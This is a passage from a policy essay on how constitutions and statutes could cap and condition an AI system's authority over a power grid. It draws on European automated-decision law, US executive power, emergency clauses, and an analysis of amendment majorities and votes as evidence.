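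The accord has the advantage of being public. In August 2026 many of the same companies agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the US government review their most advanced models, but the government kept the terms private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company has kept its promises under the framework.

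Orders from a head of government bind more firmly, but only while that person or a like-minded successor holds office. President Biden's 2023 order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports. An agency's regulation usually takes longer to undo, because the agency has to consult people and give reasons that a court can examine. Approval conditions meant to survive a change of government need at least that much protection, and probably a statute.

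### Existing statutes on automated decisions

Several European countries already limit which decisions public bodies may leave to a computer. These limits are the closest current law comes to capping AI authority, though they were written mostly with tax bills and benefit claims in mind.

France has no general law on the use of algorithms by public bodies, only a set of separate provisions (Lanna 2026, *France*). Since the EU's data protection regulation made this possible, French law has allowed some fully automated decisions that it used to forbid. Opponents of the 2018 statute that widened this permission challenged it before the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, which ruled on 12 June of that year. They argued that a self-learning algorithm can revise the rules it applies, so officials would no longer know the basis for their own decisions, and the government would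 in effect have handed its rule-making power to the machine.

The court upheld the provision because it only allowed officials to apply rules and criteria they had fixed beforehand. It pointed to three conditions. First, the authority must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and, if they ask, explain the algorithm's main features. If secrecy prevents that explanation, an algorithm may not decide alone. Second, people must be able to appeal to the authority, which may not rely solely on the algorithm when it decides the appeal. Third, the algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.

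The court also required the authority to master the system and its changes well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in plain terms, how it reached the result. The court concluded that no authority may base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

That is close to Tan's point about revision authority, and the court made it eight years earlier. A drafter could reuse the sentence for the grid, but it has two gaps. First, the owner might "validate" each revision just by clicking a button. Second, the ruling concerns individual administrative decisions, such as whether a particular student gets a university place. French law as it stands would probably not count a command that opens a switch and cuts power to four thousand homes as an individual decision, because it isn't about a named person.

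Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, which dates from 2017, allows a fully automated administrative act if a specific legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgment. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, explain that the legislature wanted to confine automation to cases that computers handle easily and courts can fully review. Tax assessment suits automation well, but police work doesn't because officers have to weigh each situation. If a legislature applied the same test to the grid, a relay that disconnects a fixed list of lines at a fixed frequency would pass, but a model that chooses between cutting off a factory and a suburb would fail because that choice requires judgment.

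Finland reached a similar result but relied more on its constitution. It has no constitutional court, so the parliament's Constitutional Law Committee reviews bills before they pass. In 2018 and 2019 the committee objected to bills that would have let agencies automate decisions, partly because Finnish officials answer personally for what they do and the bills left it unclear who would answer for a computer's decision. It asked for general legislation first, and the resulting rules have applied since May 2023. They allow an authority to automate a case only if nothing in it calls for case-by-case judgment, or if an official has already made that judgment. People must also have written the processing rules in advance, which excludes a system that learns its own rules. Reviewing a law before it takes effect has the further advantage that nobody yet depends on the system.

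The German and Finnish rules both fail to cover decisions that an official signs without checking. Huck (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Law*, calls this a façade and thinks it is the main risk of AI in public administration. He also reports that the German federal government has run autonomous administrative agents in 17 municipalities since March 2026, although section 35a wasn't designed for such systems. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer observe that fully automated decisions remain rare in Germany, partly because the law is strict, while systems that merely support officials have spread to many fields with few legal barriers. The strict rule on full automation has probably contributed to the spread of these support systems.

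The European Court of Justice closed part of this gap in a case about Schufa, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. Schufa only supplied a score, and the bank decided whether to lend. The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if it largely determines whether the bank refuses credit. Some lawyers dislike the ruling because a judge can easily check whether a human took part, but not how much the score influenced them. This is less of a problem for the grid than for a bank, since inspectors could plant errors to measure the engineers' attention.

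### When existing powers are enough

All these rules assume that an authority needs permission before it lets a machine decide. In the United States, the argument tends to start instead from powers the president already has.

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that AI could greatly enlarge presidential power without new statutes. He observes that practical limits have constrained presidents more than legal ones have. Congress has passed thousands of criminal provisions that no administration had the staff to enforce fully, so prosecutors chose their cases. If software can find every person who has overstayed a visa and draft an order against each of them, the president can fully enforce a law that Congress wrote on the assumption that nobody would.

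The second part of the argument is that AI could give presidents more control over their own staff. Nearly three million federal employees make far more decisions than one person can follow, and they can delay or misread instructions. Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts that checks every agency memo against the president's likely wishes. The president would then have an "opinion" on wetland permits and organic labels without having thought about them. He notes that the Department of Government Efficiency has already used a language model to sort federal employees' replies to an email about their jobs. He also lists three other mechanisms: emergency powers, mass personalised government messaging, and secret military systems that act too fast for Congress to supervise.

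The argument comes from a lecture that he describes as a first draft of research with a colleague, and its most alarming scenes are invented. It also assumes that courts will keep deferring to presidents, though he mentions cases in which the Supreme Court refused. Even so, the main point seems right. A safeguard triggered by new legislation would miss everything he describes, so the trigger has to apply when an AI system is put to work under an existing power.

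One possible check is the *nondelegation doctrine*, the principle that Congress may not give away its power to make laws. Under the Supreme Court's usual test, a statute that hands a decision to the executive must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Rozenshtein suggests that judges could use the doctrine to make Congress set clear standards for government AI. This would help if a statute authorised a department to use AI "as appropriate". But the Court has struck down almost no federal statutes on this ground since 1935. The doctrine also does much less to limit a president who uses AI to exercise an accepted power faster, as in most of Rozenshtein's examples, because it limits what Congress gives away.

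French constitutional law has a similar but stricter doctrine. In the same 2018 ruling, the constitutional court struck out a few words that allowed bodies "under the control of the public authority" to process data on criminal convictions. Parliament had not specified who these bodies were or what they might use the data for, and the constitution required it to settle such matters itself. A clause that allowed AI control of the grid "under the regulator's supervision" could fail in the same way. The French doctrine therefore gives a drafter a realistic prospect that a court will reject a vague grant of authority, which the American doctrine rarely does.

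Rozenshtein also recommends ordinary legislation, including a requirement that Congress authorise powerful AI systems before the executive deploys them. He acknowledges that a president can veto limits on presidential power, but he considers a constitutional amendment unrealistic, since the last one dates from 1992. Where amendment is that difficult, entrenching approval conditions in the constitution is not practical.

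### Rules on handing over state power

Countries where amendment is feasible can copy long-standing constitutional rules on transferring public powers to bodies outside the state's ordinary institutions. Giving an AI system control of a power grid resembles such a transfer.

Transfers to private bodies are at the modest end. In Germany, the state can entrust public powers to a private company only through a statute or on the basis of one, so a minister can't do it by contract alone, according to the German contribution to a survey by ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts. Applied to the grid, this rule would at least prevent the owner and its software supplier from making the decision themselves.

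Transfers of power to international bodies often face stricter requirements. Section 20 of Denmark's constitution lets parliament delegate state powers to international authorities, to an extent specified by statute. The bill needs the votes of five sixths of all members. If it gets only an ordinary majority and the government maintains it, it goes to a referendum. The section uses two of the four safeguards, a raised majority and a popular vote, as alternatives.

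In Ireland, the economist Raymond Crotty sued to stop his government from ratifying the Single European Act, a treaty that deepened European integration. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that part of the treaty went beyond what the constitution allowed. The government therefore needed a constitutional amendment, which in Ireland always requires a referendum. Irish governments have since put most of the major EU treaties to a vote. Crotty could bring his case as a citizen and change the outcome, unlike the Albanian deputies who challenged Diella.

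The United Kingdom tried to do the same by ordinary statute. The European Union Act 2011 required a referendum before the government could agree to various transfers of power to the EU. No referendum took place under it, and in 2018 Parliament repealed it by an ordinary majority as part of leaving the EU. The Act had lost its purpose by then, but its repeal confirms that a referendum requirement is only as strong as the document containing it, and that a legislature can repeal a statutory one without asking the voters.

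The comparison with AI holds in that both transfers move a power away from people whom voters can dismiss, and taking it back gets harder as staff leave and others come to rely on the new arrangement. Both kinds of transfer can also grow through practice after they are approved. The Danish requirement to specify the extent of the power addresses that last problem, and it would suit the grid well because parliament would have to name the lines, the actions and the limits.

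The comparison with international organisations fails because of who receives the power. An international organisation is a legal person with its own officials and usually its own court, while an AI system is not a legal person and has neither. A government could borrow the Albanian court's reasoning about Diella and argue that a transfer clause never applies to an AI system, because nobody has received anything. A clause modelled on section 20 would therefore have to refer to what the system can do without human approval, whether or not it "holds" a power. Treaties are also rare and have a date of signature, whereas a country may have hundreds of AI systems, each of which changes several times a year. Huck counts 265 on a single German government marketplace. No parliament could assemble a five-sixths majority for each of them, so a clause of this kind can work only for a short list of the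 most serious powers.

### Temporary authority in an emergency

Every approval condition takes time, and a storm can bring down power lines in an afternoon. If the law has no emergency clause, the owner will be tempted to break it. But a generous clause will end up overriding the law's other conditions, as often happens with emergency powers. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies still in force in the United States.

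He describes an AI-assisted attack on the country's infrastructure, such as its power grid, during which the president orders automated monitoring of networks and payments. The crisis passes in 48 hours, but the monitoring continues. He adds that the president's own AI systems might soon assess the threats and so help decide what counts as an emergency. He would limit emergency declarations to 30 or 60 days unless Congress renews them.

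A much shorter limit appears in the "Gardener Federation", a constitution for humans and AI systems that Lucas Assis, an independent researcher in Brazil, published on the Effective Altruism Forum. It is a forum proposal that nobody has formally reviewed or put into practice. Assis takes his model from the dictators of the Roman Republic, who held almost unlimited power for a short, fixed term. The steps are as follows:

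- Two oversight bodies each vote by two thirds to declare an emergency. Members who vote yes give up their posts until the outcome is known, which is meant to discourage casual use.
- A random draw selects one "Warden" from a list of 7 to 20 people or AI systems that the overseers approved beforehand without knowing their identities.
- The Warden receives a cryptographic key that works for exactly 72 hours. It can't be used to change the constitution, alter the records or extend its own term.
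- When the time runs out the key stops working and any unconfirmed command becomes void. The Warden must then face an inquiry within 24 hours.

The power ends by default, so nobody has to find the courage or the votes to take it away. A grid operator could start building end dates into access rights tomorrow. But a member who has to resign in order to vote yes may hesitate as much in a real emergency as in a false one. Assis also admits that he has not set the thresholds for an emergency, which is most of what such a clause is for. And harm done during the emergency can outlast the access. If the Warden cut power to an aluminium smelter in the first hour, the metal would solidify and would still be solid when the access expired.

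An overload on the grid can spread from line to line within seconds, too fast for anyone to grant an AI system new authority. If the owner wants the system to act in such an emergency, parliament and the regulator need to have approved standing authority beforehand, and calling it an "emergency mode" shouldn't lower the requirements. Officials have time to decide during a storm or staff shortage that lasts days, so only these slower emergencies need a clause on temporary authority.

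The owner should not be able to grant that authority to itself, because it stands to gain if the arrangement becomes permanent. The regulator could grant it at the owner's request, based on facts that people can check without the AI system's help, such as the number of lines out of service. Seventy-two hours would be a sensible first limit for a storm, although no evidence favours that figure over 48 or 96. After that, only the legislature should be able to renew the authority, for a fixed period and a limited number of times.

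When the emergency permission lapses, the operator should also cancel the passwords and network connections it created for the emergency and restore every setting the system changed, unless an engineer decides to keep one. Engineers must stay on duty throughout so that someone can take back control. Some powers should remain off limits even in an emergency such as a storm, including the power to rewrite the limits on the system's own authority. The owner will want to cite three good days in a crisis as proof that the system deserves permanent control. The law should require the owner to apply for that control in the ordinary way, and the examiners can decide how much weight such unusual days deserve.

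### Text that ages

An obvious objection to putting any of this in a constitution is that AI changes monthly and constitutions change perhaps once in a generation. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A constitution containing that threshold would have needed two amendments in four months. The company also found lists of required safeguards "overly rigid" for future models and now prefers to ask for a convincing argument that the risk is under control.

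The usual reply is that a constitution can contain the principle and leave the numbers to a statute. The French and German rules partly support this. The French judges wrote about who controls a change of rules, and what they wrote applies to today's language models as well as it did to the software of 2018. The German section depends on categories (administrative act, fully automated, discretion), and Huck finds that the newest systems don't fit them.

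A principle can also be so broad that it lasts indefinitely but prevents nothing. Article 12 of the constitution of Bremen, a German city-state, has ranked human beings above technology and machines since 1947. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer connect it with the German habit of keeping electronic procedures voluntary, so it may have had some influence. But an engineer could not tell from it whether the grid's AI system may open a switch. Both sides would claim that the article supports them, and the owner would argue that faster switching serves human beings.

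It seems best to put the general rule in the constitution and leave the details to statute and regulation. A constitution might provide that no AI system may cut off an essential service, or change the limits that people have set for it, without a person's approval of that action, unless a statute expressly allows it and the approval conditions have been met. That wording contains no numbers and names no technology except "AI system". A statute would define that term and state how many customers must lose service, and for how many minutes, before it counts as cut off. The regulator would write the test methods, which will need revising most often.

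Splitting the rule this way lets a government that can't repeal the principle make it ineffective, for example by defining "essential service" so that a blackout counts only if it affects ten million people. The constitution could guard against this by making the numbers easier to tighten than to loosen. An ordinary majority could lower the limit on customers, but raising it would take the same majority as an expansion of authority. This works for quantities where one direction is clearly stricter, but less well for definitions, because lawyers can argue over which version is stricter and courts would have to decide.

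Anthropic not only had to correct its thresholds repeatedly but also gave up a principle, its pledge to pause, because it considered the change in circumstances decisive. A legislature under pressure from foreign competitors could reach the same conclusion about its own principles. Entrenchment would usefully slow a panicked decision, but it would also delay a change based on something the legislature had learned.

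For that reason an unamendable clause is hard to justify for most of this subject. Germany's Basic Law has one in Article 79(3), which protects human dignity, democracy and the federal structure from any amendment. Germans had recently seen what happens when a state abandons those principles. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems that run infrastructure. If a clause turned out to be mistaken, a country could only ignore it, have judges reinterpret it beyond recognition, or replace the constitution, and all three would damage much more than the clause.

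The Gardener Federation shows how an unamendable clause could go wrong. Its Article 0 requires that reversing a decision never cost more than the decision itself, and the system blocks any action it can't compute a way to reverse. Cutting power to a smelter costs almost nothing, but thawing the smelter afterwards costs a great deal. Read strictly, the article would therefore forbid the AI system to shed load even when cutting off one district would save the whole region, and no later majority could amend the article.

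The strongest candidate for permanent protection is a much narrower rule that bars any AI system from voting on or adopting changes to the constitution, including changes to the limits on AI authority. Discoveries about grids or models seem unlikely to make people regret that rule, although some who expect AI systems to deserve political rights one day would object to it. A drafter who prefers not to bind future generations can protect the amendment procedure instead. Otherwise, a government with a bare majority might change the rule that requires a larger one, then remove the approval conditions.

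## Setting the majority for an amendment

A drafter who requires a two-thirds majority must also decide whom the two thirds is counted from, how many times they vote and who else must agree. These choices arise both when lawmakers amend the constitution and when they approve a single expansion of an AI system's authority, and they can matter more than the fraction.

Whether an amendment passes can depend on which members the law counts, as a vote in Greece shows. On 16 September 2026 the Greek parliament voted on adding a clause about AI to the constitution, with 161 yes, 95 no and 37 "present", according to Skai's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026). Greece requires yes votes from three fifths of all 300 members, which is 180, so the clause fell 19 votes short. It would also have failed if the law required three fifths of those who took part, which is 176. If Greece counted only the yes and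 no votes, the clause would have needed 154 votes and passed.

For amendments that expand an AI system's authority, it seems safer to calculate the majority from all members, so that the few who attend a late sitting can't give the system control of the power grid. The drawback is that a member who is ill or undecided has the same effect as one who votes against. Skai explains that "present" in this vote meant declining to take a position for the time being.

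A second chamber is a useful check if its members are chosen in a different way or at a different time from those of the first. If one party controls both chambers, the second vote mostly repeats the first. Requiring one vote before an election and another after it gives the public a chance to replace the members in between, though this can take years, and other issues will probably decide the election.

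Requiring regional majorities protects places that a national majority might ignore, but it can give very few people a veto. Missouri's Amendment 4, which voters rejected in August 2026, would have required citizens' amendments to win in all eight of the state's congressional districts. Common Dreams' *By 60-Point Margin, Missouri Voters Reject GOP Push* reported opponents' warning that a proposal could fail with 95% support. That figure is about right, because if turnout were equal everywhere, a bare majority in one district, or a little over 6% of the state's voters, could block a change that everyone else wanted. For a regional grid, it makes sense to require the consent of the region that could lose power, but giving every other region a veto as well would be much harder to defend.

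### The Greek clause on AI

The proposed Greek clause would require AI to serve individual freedom and social prosperity, so that people reduce its risks and use its benefits. WOKV's *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI* reports that Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis presented the revision as a way to protect future generations, given worldwide concern about what AI could do to democracy and humanity.

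The clause gives AI a purpose, but it doesn't identify any decision that an AI system may not take, or anyone who must agree before a system gains more power. Like Bremen's article on human beings and machines, it is too broad to settle whether the grid's AI system may open a switch. An opinion article in To Vima, written early in the debate, warned that putting AI in the constitution could be "a nod to progress rather than a legal commitment". The wording that reached the vote mostly justifies that warning, although judges might still use the clause to interpret an unclear statute.

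The Greek amendment procedure is more useful to a drafter than the clause. Under Article 110 of the constitution, which Ellada24 reproduces in English, one parliament decides which provisions need revision, in two votes at least a month apart. The next parliament, after an election, decides on the revisions. If a proposal gets at least 180 votes in the first parliament, it needs only 151 in the next. If it gets a majority but fewer than 180, it needs 180 in the next. Protothema's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) reported that all 33 proposals from the governing party, New Democracy, received between 158 and 161 votes. Each therefore needs 180 in the next parliament.

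The opposition parties had a tactical reason to withhold support. According to the Athens-Macedonian News Agency's *Βουλή* (2026), they told the revision committee that they wouldn't give the government a "blank cheque" because they wanted a say over the final wording in the next parliament, and perhaps the chance to block some changes.

The previous revision explains their caution. In 2019 the first parliament gave the article on electing the president 224 votes, so the next parliament could change its content with 151 (Protothema, *Greek House passes reform decoupling election of President from early Parliamntary dissolution*). New Democracy won the election in between and passed several of its own proposals with 158 votes, while Syriza, which had governed during the earlier vote, opposed the new rules on the president (Protothema, *Constitutional revisions approved*, 2019). Parties that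 help reach 180 votes in the first parliament can therefore lose control of the text in the second.

A drafter of approval conditions should require the higher majority for an amendment's final wording rather than for the earlier decision that an amendment is needed. Otherwise 180 members could agree that the constitution needs a limit on AI, and 151 members of the next parliament could write a limit so loose that it permits nearly everything.

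The AI clause is unlikely to pass in the next parliament. Mitsotakis has repeatedly ruled out an early vote and plans to hold the election in 2027, according to iefimerida's *Mitsotakis Puts Greece's Ruling Party on Election Footing*. An October 2026 poll projected 122 seats for New Democracy in a parliament of nine parties, 58 short of the 180 needed (Dnews' *Greece’s Ruling Party Struggles as Cost-of-Living Anger Fuels Political Fragmentation*). A November poll put the party slightly higher, at 27.2% of voting intentions. Extra votes would most likely come from the members who answered "present". Their 37 votes, added to the 161 votes for the clause, would have made 198, but the election will change who holds those seats.

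A parliament this divided might also fail to form a government and dissolve almost at once. Some constitutional scholars think such a "one-day parliament" would cancel the whole revision, because Article 110 assigns the decision to the next parliament at its first session. Government sources reply that a one-day parliament doesn't count as a session, citing a court ruling about time limits in a criminal case, according to Protothema's *Step by step constitutional revision in Greece* (2026). An amendment process that spans an election should specify what happens if the new parliament dissolves before it can act.

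### What a vote can tell about safety

One argument for requiring a larger majority is that wrongly expanding an AI system's authority could do far more damage than wrongly refusing to, so lawmakers should need stronger evidence before they approve an expansion. We can estimate how much stronger the evidence should be and how many votes would provide it.

Let *p* be the probability that the grid system is safe with its new authority. Wrongly granting the authority costs C1, and wrongly refusing it costs C2. The expected cost of granting is (1 − *p*) × C1, because the loss occurs only if the system is unsafe. The expected cost of refusing is *p* × C2. Granting is the cheaper choice when

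*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If wrongly granting authority and wrongly refusing it are equally harmful, a probability above 50% that the grant is right is enough. If a wrong grant is 100 times as harmful as a wrong refusal, lawmakers should want a probability above 100/101, or about 99%.

Now suppose that *n* members each form their own opinion about whether the system is safe, that each is right with probability *r*, and that their errors are unrelated. Before the vote, safe and unsafe are equally likely. Each yes vote multiplies the odds of safety by *r*/(1 − *r*), and each no vote divides them by the same amount. After *k* yes votes and *n* − *k* no votes, the odds are

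(*r*/(1 − *r*))^(2*k* − *n*).

The members should grant the authority if these odds exceed C1/C2. Taking logarithms gives the lead that the yes side needs:

2*k* − *n* > ln(C1/C2) / ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)).

With *r* = 0.55, members do only slightly better than a coin toss. If C1/C2 is 100, the right-hand side is 4.605/0.2007, or about 22.9. In a house of 300, 161 yes votes give a lead of 22 and odds of about 83 to 1, which is too low. With 162 yes votes, the lead is 24 and the odds are about 123 to 1, which is enough. That is 54% of the house, well below the usual supermajorities.

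The answer is far more sensitive to some assumptions than to others:

| Assumption | Yes votes needed out of 300 |
|---|---|
| *r* = 0.55, and a wrong grant costs 100 times as much | 162 |
| The same, but a wrong grant costs 1,000 times as much | 168 |
| The same as the first row, but *r* = 0.51 | 208 |
| The same as the first row, but *r* = 0.50 | No number is enough |
| The same as the first row, but members vote as 15 equal blocs | Not even all 300 |

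Making the possible damage ten times worse raises the required majority by only six votes. Party discipline matters much more. If 15 party leaders each decide for 20 members, and each leader is right 55% of the time, the 300 votes reflect only 15 opinions. Even if all 15 leaders vote yes, the odds that the amendment is safe are only about 20 to 1. It would take 23 such blocs, all voting yes, to bring the odds above 100 to 1.

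The Greek votes look much more like bloc votes than independent opinions. The number of yes votes varied by only three across proposals on subjects as different as AI, taxation, animal protection and the president's term. According to *Greece is revising its constitution* (Mareta, 2026), only New Democracy's members and some independents voted for them. The 161 votes are therefore fairly good evidence of what the party leadership wanted, but almost no evidence about AI.

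A free vote, in which parties let members decide for themselves, would help only partly. If all 300 members read the same safety report and the report is wrong, they will tend to make the same mistake. Two reports from teams that work separately would probably add more information than another 50 votes. An amendment could also require some votes from outside the governing party, but the Greek parliament has 52 independents, and Mareta notes that some of them support almost every government bill. A government could therefore meet that requirement without persuading any real opponents.

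The calculation assumes that nobody knows anything about the system before the vote, but there may already be evidence. Suppose the system's record and a test of taking back control from it had already shown that it was five times as likely to be safe as unsafe. Fifteen unanimous blocs would then raise the odds that it is safe to just over 100 to 1. Most of the evidence about safety has to come from engineers and inspectors, because a parliament whose members vote with their parties can add very little, whatever majority the constitution requires.

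A high threshold can still be justified as a test of consent. People who might lose their electricity have an interest in who made the decision as well as in whether it was correct. For this purpose a party's votes do count, because the party represents the people who elected it. The calculation can't determine how broad the agreement should be, and three fifths and two thirds are both conventions.

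### Waiting for better evidence

The cost rule treats the vote as a single choice between yes and no. Lawmakers can usually also wait, and waiting is worth more when they couldn't undo a mistake.

Suppose the grid system is 99.5% likely to be safe, which is above the 99% that the rule for a single vote requires. Wrongly granting the authority causes a loss of 100 units, and refusing it for good causes a loss of one unit if the system is safe. Granting it today therefore has an expected loss of 0.5 units. Suppose also that a year's delay causes a loss of 0.05 units if the system is safe, and that a trial during that year would expose half of all unsafe systems. Waiting then has an expected loss of about 0.30 units: 0.05 from the delay and 0.25 from the unsafe systems that the trial misses. Lawmakers should therefore wait, even though the system meets the threshold for a single vote. With these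 figures, the trial would only have to expose about one unsafe system in ten to justify the delay.

There is some reason to require a raised majority. A proposal that fails can come back next year with better evidence, but a grant of authority that turns out badly may do damage that no later vote can repair. The argument is weaker if people can withdraw the authority after the first small mistake, because a wrong grant then does less harm and early use of the system partly serves as a trial.

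A delay between votes is useful only if members learn something during it. The first Greek vote on the AI clause was 161 to 94, with 39 voting present, and the second was 161 to 95, with 37 voting present, so the compulsory gap between them had almost no effect on the count. A law that requires two votes on the grid system should also require the owner to publish new test results before the second vote and show members which results have changed.

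### Whether a high threshold makes change rare

Political scientists disagree about how much formal thresholds affect the number of amendments. Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, argue that a country's habits matter more. In their data, how often a country amended its previous constitution predicts how often it will amend the present one better than the difficulty of the formal procedure does. Tsebelis (2022), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, measures difficulty by the institutions and majorities that have to agree, and finds that democracies with stricter rules amend their constitutions less.

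The two findings conflict less than their titles imply, because a low threshold permits frequent amendment without causing it. Countries with easy rules can therefore differ widely in how often they amend. A country may also choose a high threshold because it already dislikes constitutional change, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Neither study examined limits on AI, where pressure for change from companies and foreign competition may be much stronger than usual.

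The distribution of seats in parliament seems to matter at least as much as the majority the constitution requires. In 2019, 11 of the 28 articles of the Greek constitution that came to a vote received more than 180 votes. In 2026, under the same threshold, none of the governing party's 33 proposals did.

Armenia's constitution requires two thirds of all members of parliament, or 70 of 105, to put a new constitution to a referendum. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan's party won 64 seats in June 2026. Vedomosti's *Пашинян пригрозил не допустить оппозицию к возможным досрочным выборам* (2026) reported that the party kept its ordinary majority but lost the two-thirds majority it had held before. It then needed six opposition votes to reach the threshold.

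Pashinyan then described how he might get those votes. His party could organise a demonstration outside parliament to press opposition members into agreeing. If that failed, he would consider early elections, but only if it was completely certain that the present opposition would not return. He also hoped to find an offer the opposition couldn't refuse. Some of this is ordinary bargaining, but a supermajority is poor evidence of agreement if members vote yes because they fear losing their seats.

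Before choosing a threshold, a drafter could check how often one party or a stable coalition could have reached it alone in the last ten or so parliaments. If one could have done so most of the time, the higher threshold adds little protection. If no imaginable coalition could reach it, as might happen with Denmark's five-sixths requirement in a badly split parliament, the rule is close to a ban, and it would be more honest to debate it as one.

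### Making withdrawal easier than the grant

The main objection to a supermajority is that it lets a minority overrule everyone else. According to CBS News' *Proposition 43 rejected by California voters, AP projects*, critics made this argument against a 2026 California measure that would have raised the vote needed for some local taxes to two thirds. They said just over a third of voters could block a tax that nearly 67% wanted. Under a three-fifths rule in a house of 300, 121 members are enough to block a grant.

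One safeguard is to make the authority easier to withdraw than to grant. If granting it takes 180 votes but withdrawing it takes only a simple majority of 151, a minority that likes the arrangement can't keep it in place after the system proves unreliable or people change their minds. If both decisions required a two-thirds vote, just over a third of the members could preserve an authority that most had come to think was a mistake.

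The cost rule supports requiring even fewer votes to withdraw authority. If a wrong grant does 100 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the system should keep its authority only while the probability that it is safe stays above 99%. Suppose 300 members reconsider the question independently, starting from even odds. If 139 vote to withdraw the authority, it should end, because only 161 members still support it and 162 are needed.

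Letting 139 members out of 300 switch the system off would still be a bad law. Parties would use the power to extract concessions, and grid operators could not plan around it. A better compromise is to require an ordinary majority to switch the system off, and to let the regulator suspend it immediately for reasons set out in the statute. The legislature could then decide within a fixed time whether to restore it. Restoring it after a serious failure should require the same majority as the original grant of authority.

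Withdrawal also has risks. If the grid's owner has let its control-room staff go, a sudden return to manual switching could cause a blackout, so the legal threshold for withdrawal is only useful if people can still run the grid. Owners may also hesitate to pay for a system that the next government could remove with a bare majority, which will keep out some good systems.

Unequal thresholds also don't help a majority that can't get a beneficial system it wants. If faster switching would prevent a dangerous blackout every winter, the 121 members who block it harm others. One remedy is to adapt the Greek alternatives and allow a grant either by 180 votes now or by 151 votes in each of two successive parliaments. A minority could then delay the change past an election, but it couldn't stop a majority that lasted. The second route should require fresh evidence for each vote, or the owner could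 wait for two friendly parliaments.

### Who may raise the threshold

The people who set a threshold can use it against their opponents. KBIA's *Missouri lawmakers pass gerrymandered congressional map, initiative petition limits* (2025) reported that Missouri's legislature put Amendment 4 on the ballot in September 2025, after Senate Republicans cut off a Democratic filibuster and passed it 21 to 11. Amendments proposed by citizens would have had to win all eight districts, while the legislature's own amendments would still have needed only a simple statewide majority, according to KBIA's *Missouri voters reject Amendment 4* (2026). Supporters said the change would give rural voters a stronger voice. With more than 95% of the votes counted, 80.3% of voters had rejected it.

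A government that wanted to expand AI authority could use the same trick. It could require a two-thirds vote for any new limit on AI but only an ordinary majority for new grants of authority, then describe the result as strong constitutional protection. When a clause raises the required majority, the reader should check whether it makes expanding or limiting AI authority harder.

In November, Missouri voters approved a measure that binds the legislature instead. Under Amendment 6, at least 80% of both houses must agree to propose a change to a measure that citizens have passed, and voters then decide on the change. The amendment also covers measures passed as far back as 2010, which could lead to a court challenge. It passed by 60% to 40%, according to KCUR's *Missouri voters gave 2 big wins to direct democracy* (2026), so a 60% majority of voters set an 80% requirement for legislators.

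A proposed amendment to California's constitution, ACA 13, offered a general solution to this problem. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's summary, it would have required any state ballot measure that raises a future vote requirement to meet that requirement itself, so a proposal for a two-thirds rule would have needed two thirds of the vote. The legislature withdrew ACA 13 on 25 June 2026, before voters could decide on it. The withdrawal also needed a two-thirds vote (California Legislature, *Withdrawal of Assembly Constitutional Amendment No. 13 of the 2023–24 Regular Session*, 2026).

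The withdrawal was part of a deal with the backers of a citizens' initiative that would have required a two-thirds vote for local taxes. Both measures came off the ballot and Proposition 43 replaced them, according to the law firm Burke, Williams & Sorensen. Proposition 43 would have required a two-thirds vote for local special taxes proposed by voters, but it needed only a simple majority to pass. The Associated Press projected in November that voters had rejected it.

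ACA 13 would have applied to constitutional amendments that reach the ballot by initiative, according to *Protect and Retain the Majority Vote Act (ACA 13)*, an explanation from CSDA, an association of California's special districts. It would probably not have covered a proposal that came from the legislature, as Proposition 43 did.

Voters are often wary of higher thresholds even without such a rule. In November 2026, voters in North and South Dakota rejected a 60% requirement for constitutional amendments. According to Edwards's *Voters approve two measures to expand the initiative and referendum process*, US voters decided 39 measures to restrict the initiative and referendum process between 2000 and August 2026, and approved 17. The 39 include other kinds of restrictions, so the figures don't isolate thresholds, but they suggest that nobody should rely on voters always rejecting a higher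 threshold.

ACA 13's principle is attractive for rules on AI authority. Without it, 51% of members could pass a rule this year that prevents 65% from changing anything next year. If a rule can bind a majority that large, it seems fair to require an equally large majority to pass it.

The Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association, which backed the two-thirds rule for local taxes, called ACA 13 a "poison pill" in *Taxpayers Win in Sacramento with Unprecedented Support for Two-Thirds Vote Requirement* (2026). The association had an obvious interest, but its complaint has some merit because the principle favours whatever threshold a country already has. Most countries have no constitutional limit on AI authority, so just over a third of the members could use the principle to block the first such limit, while companies kept expanding their systems under ordinary law.

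A reasonable compromise would let an ordinary majority adopt a raised threshold for a fixed period, perhaps five years, but require a vote that meets that threshold to make it permanent. Lawmakers could then act quickly without indefinitely binding their successors to a restriction that only a bare majority had supported.

Lowering a permanent threshold should require the majority that the threshold currently sets. Armenia's draft constitution would reduce the share of parliament needed to call a referendum, but only after the draft had passed, so the government still needs 70 votes. According to *Ինչու է Սահմանադրությունը դարձել շապիկ Հայաստանի քաղաքական ղեկավարների ձեռքին* (2026), in the Armenian newspaper Irates, the justice minister has hinted at another way to hold a referendum, on the ground that the right to one belongs directly to the people. Vardan Poghosyan, who helped write the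 present constitution, replies that there is no lawful way to bypass parliament. A clause on AI authority could prevent that argument by stating that its amendment procedure is the only one and that a referendum without the required vote in parliament has no legal effect.

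## Setting the track-record requirement

Most of the evidence that a system is safe has to come from its past work rather than from a vote. A *track-record requirement* sets how much of that work an operator must show, and how good it must be, before the system's authority can expand. If the law only requires "a record of reliability", the operator will choose the period, the cases and the meaning of "reliable", probably in ways that suit it.

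### What to count

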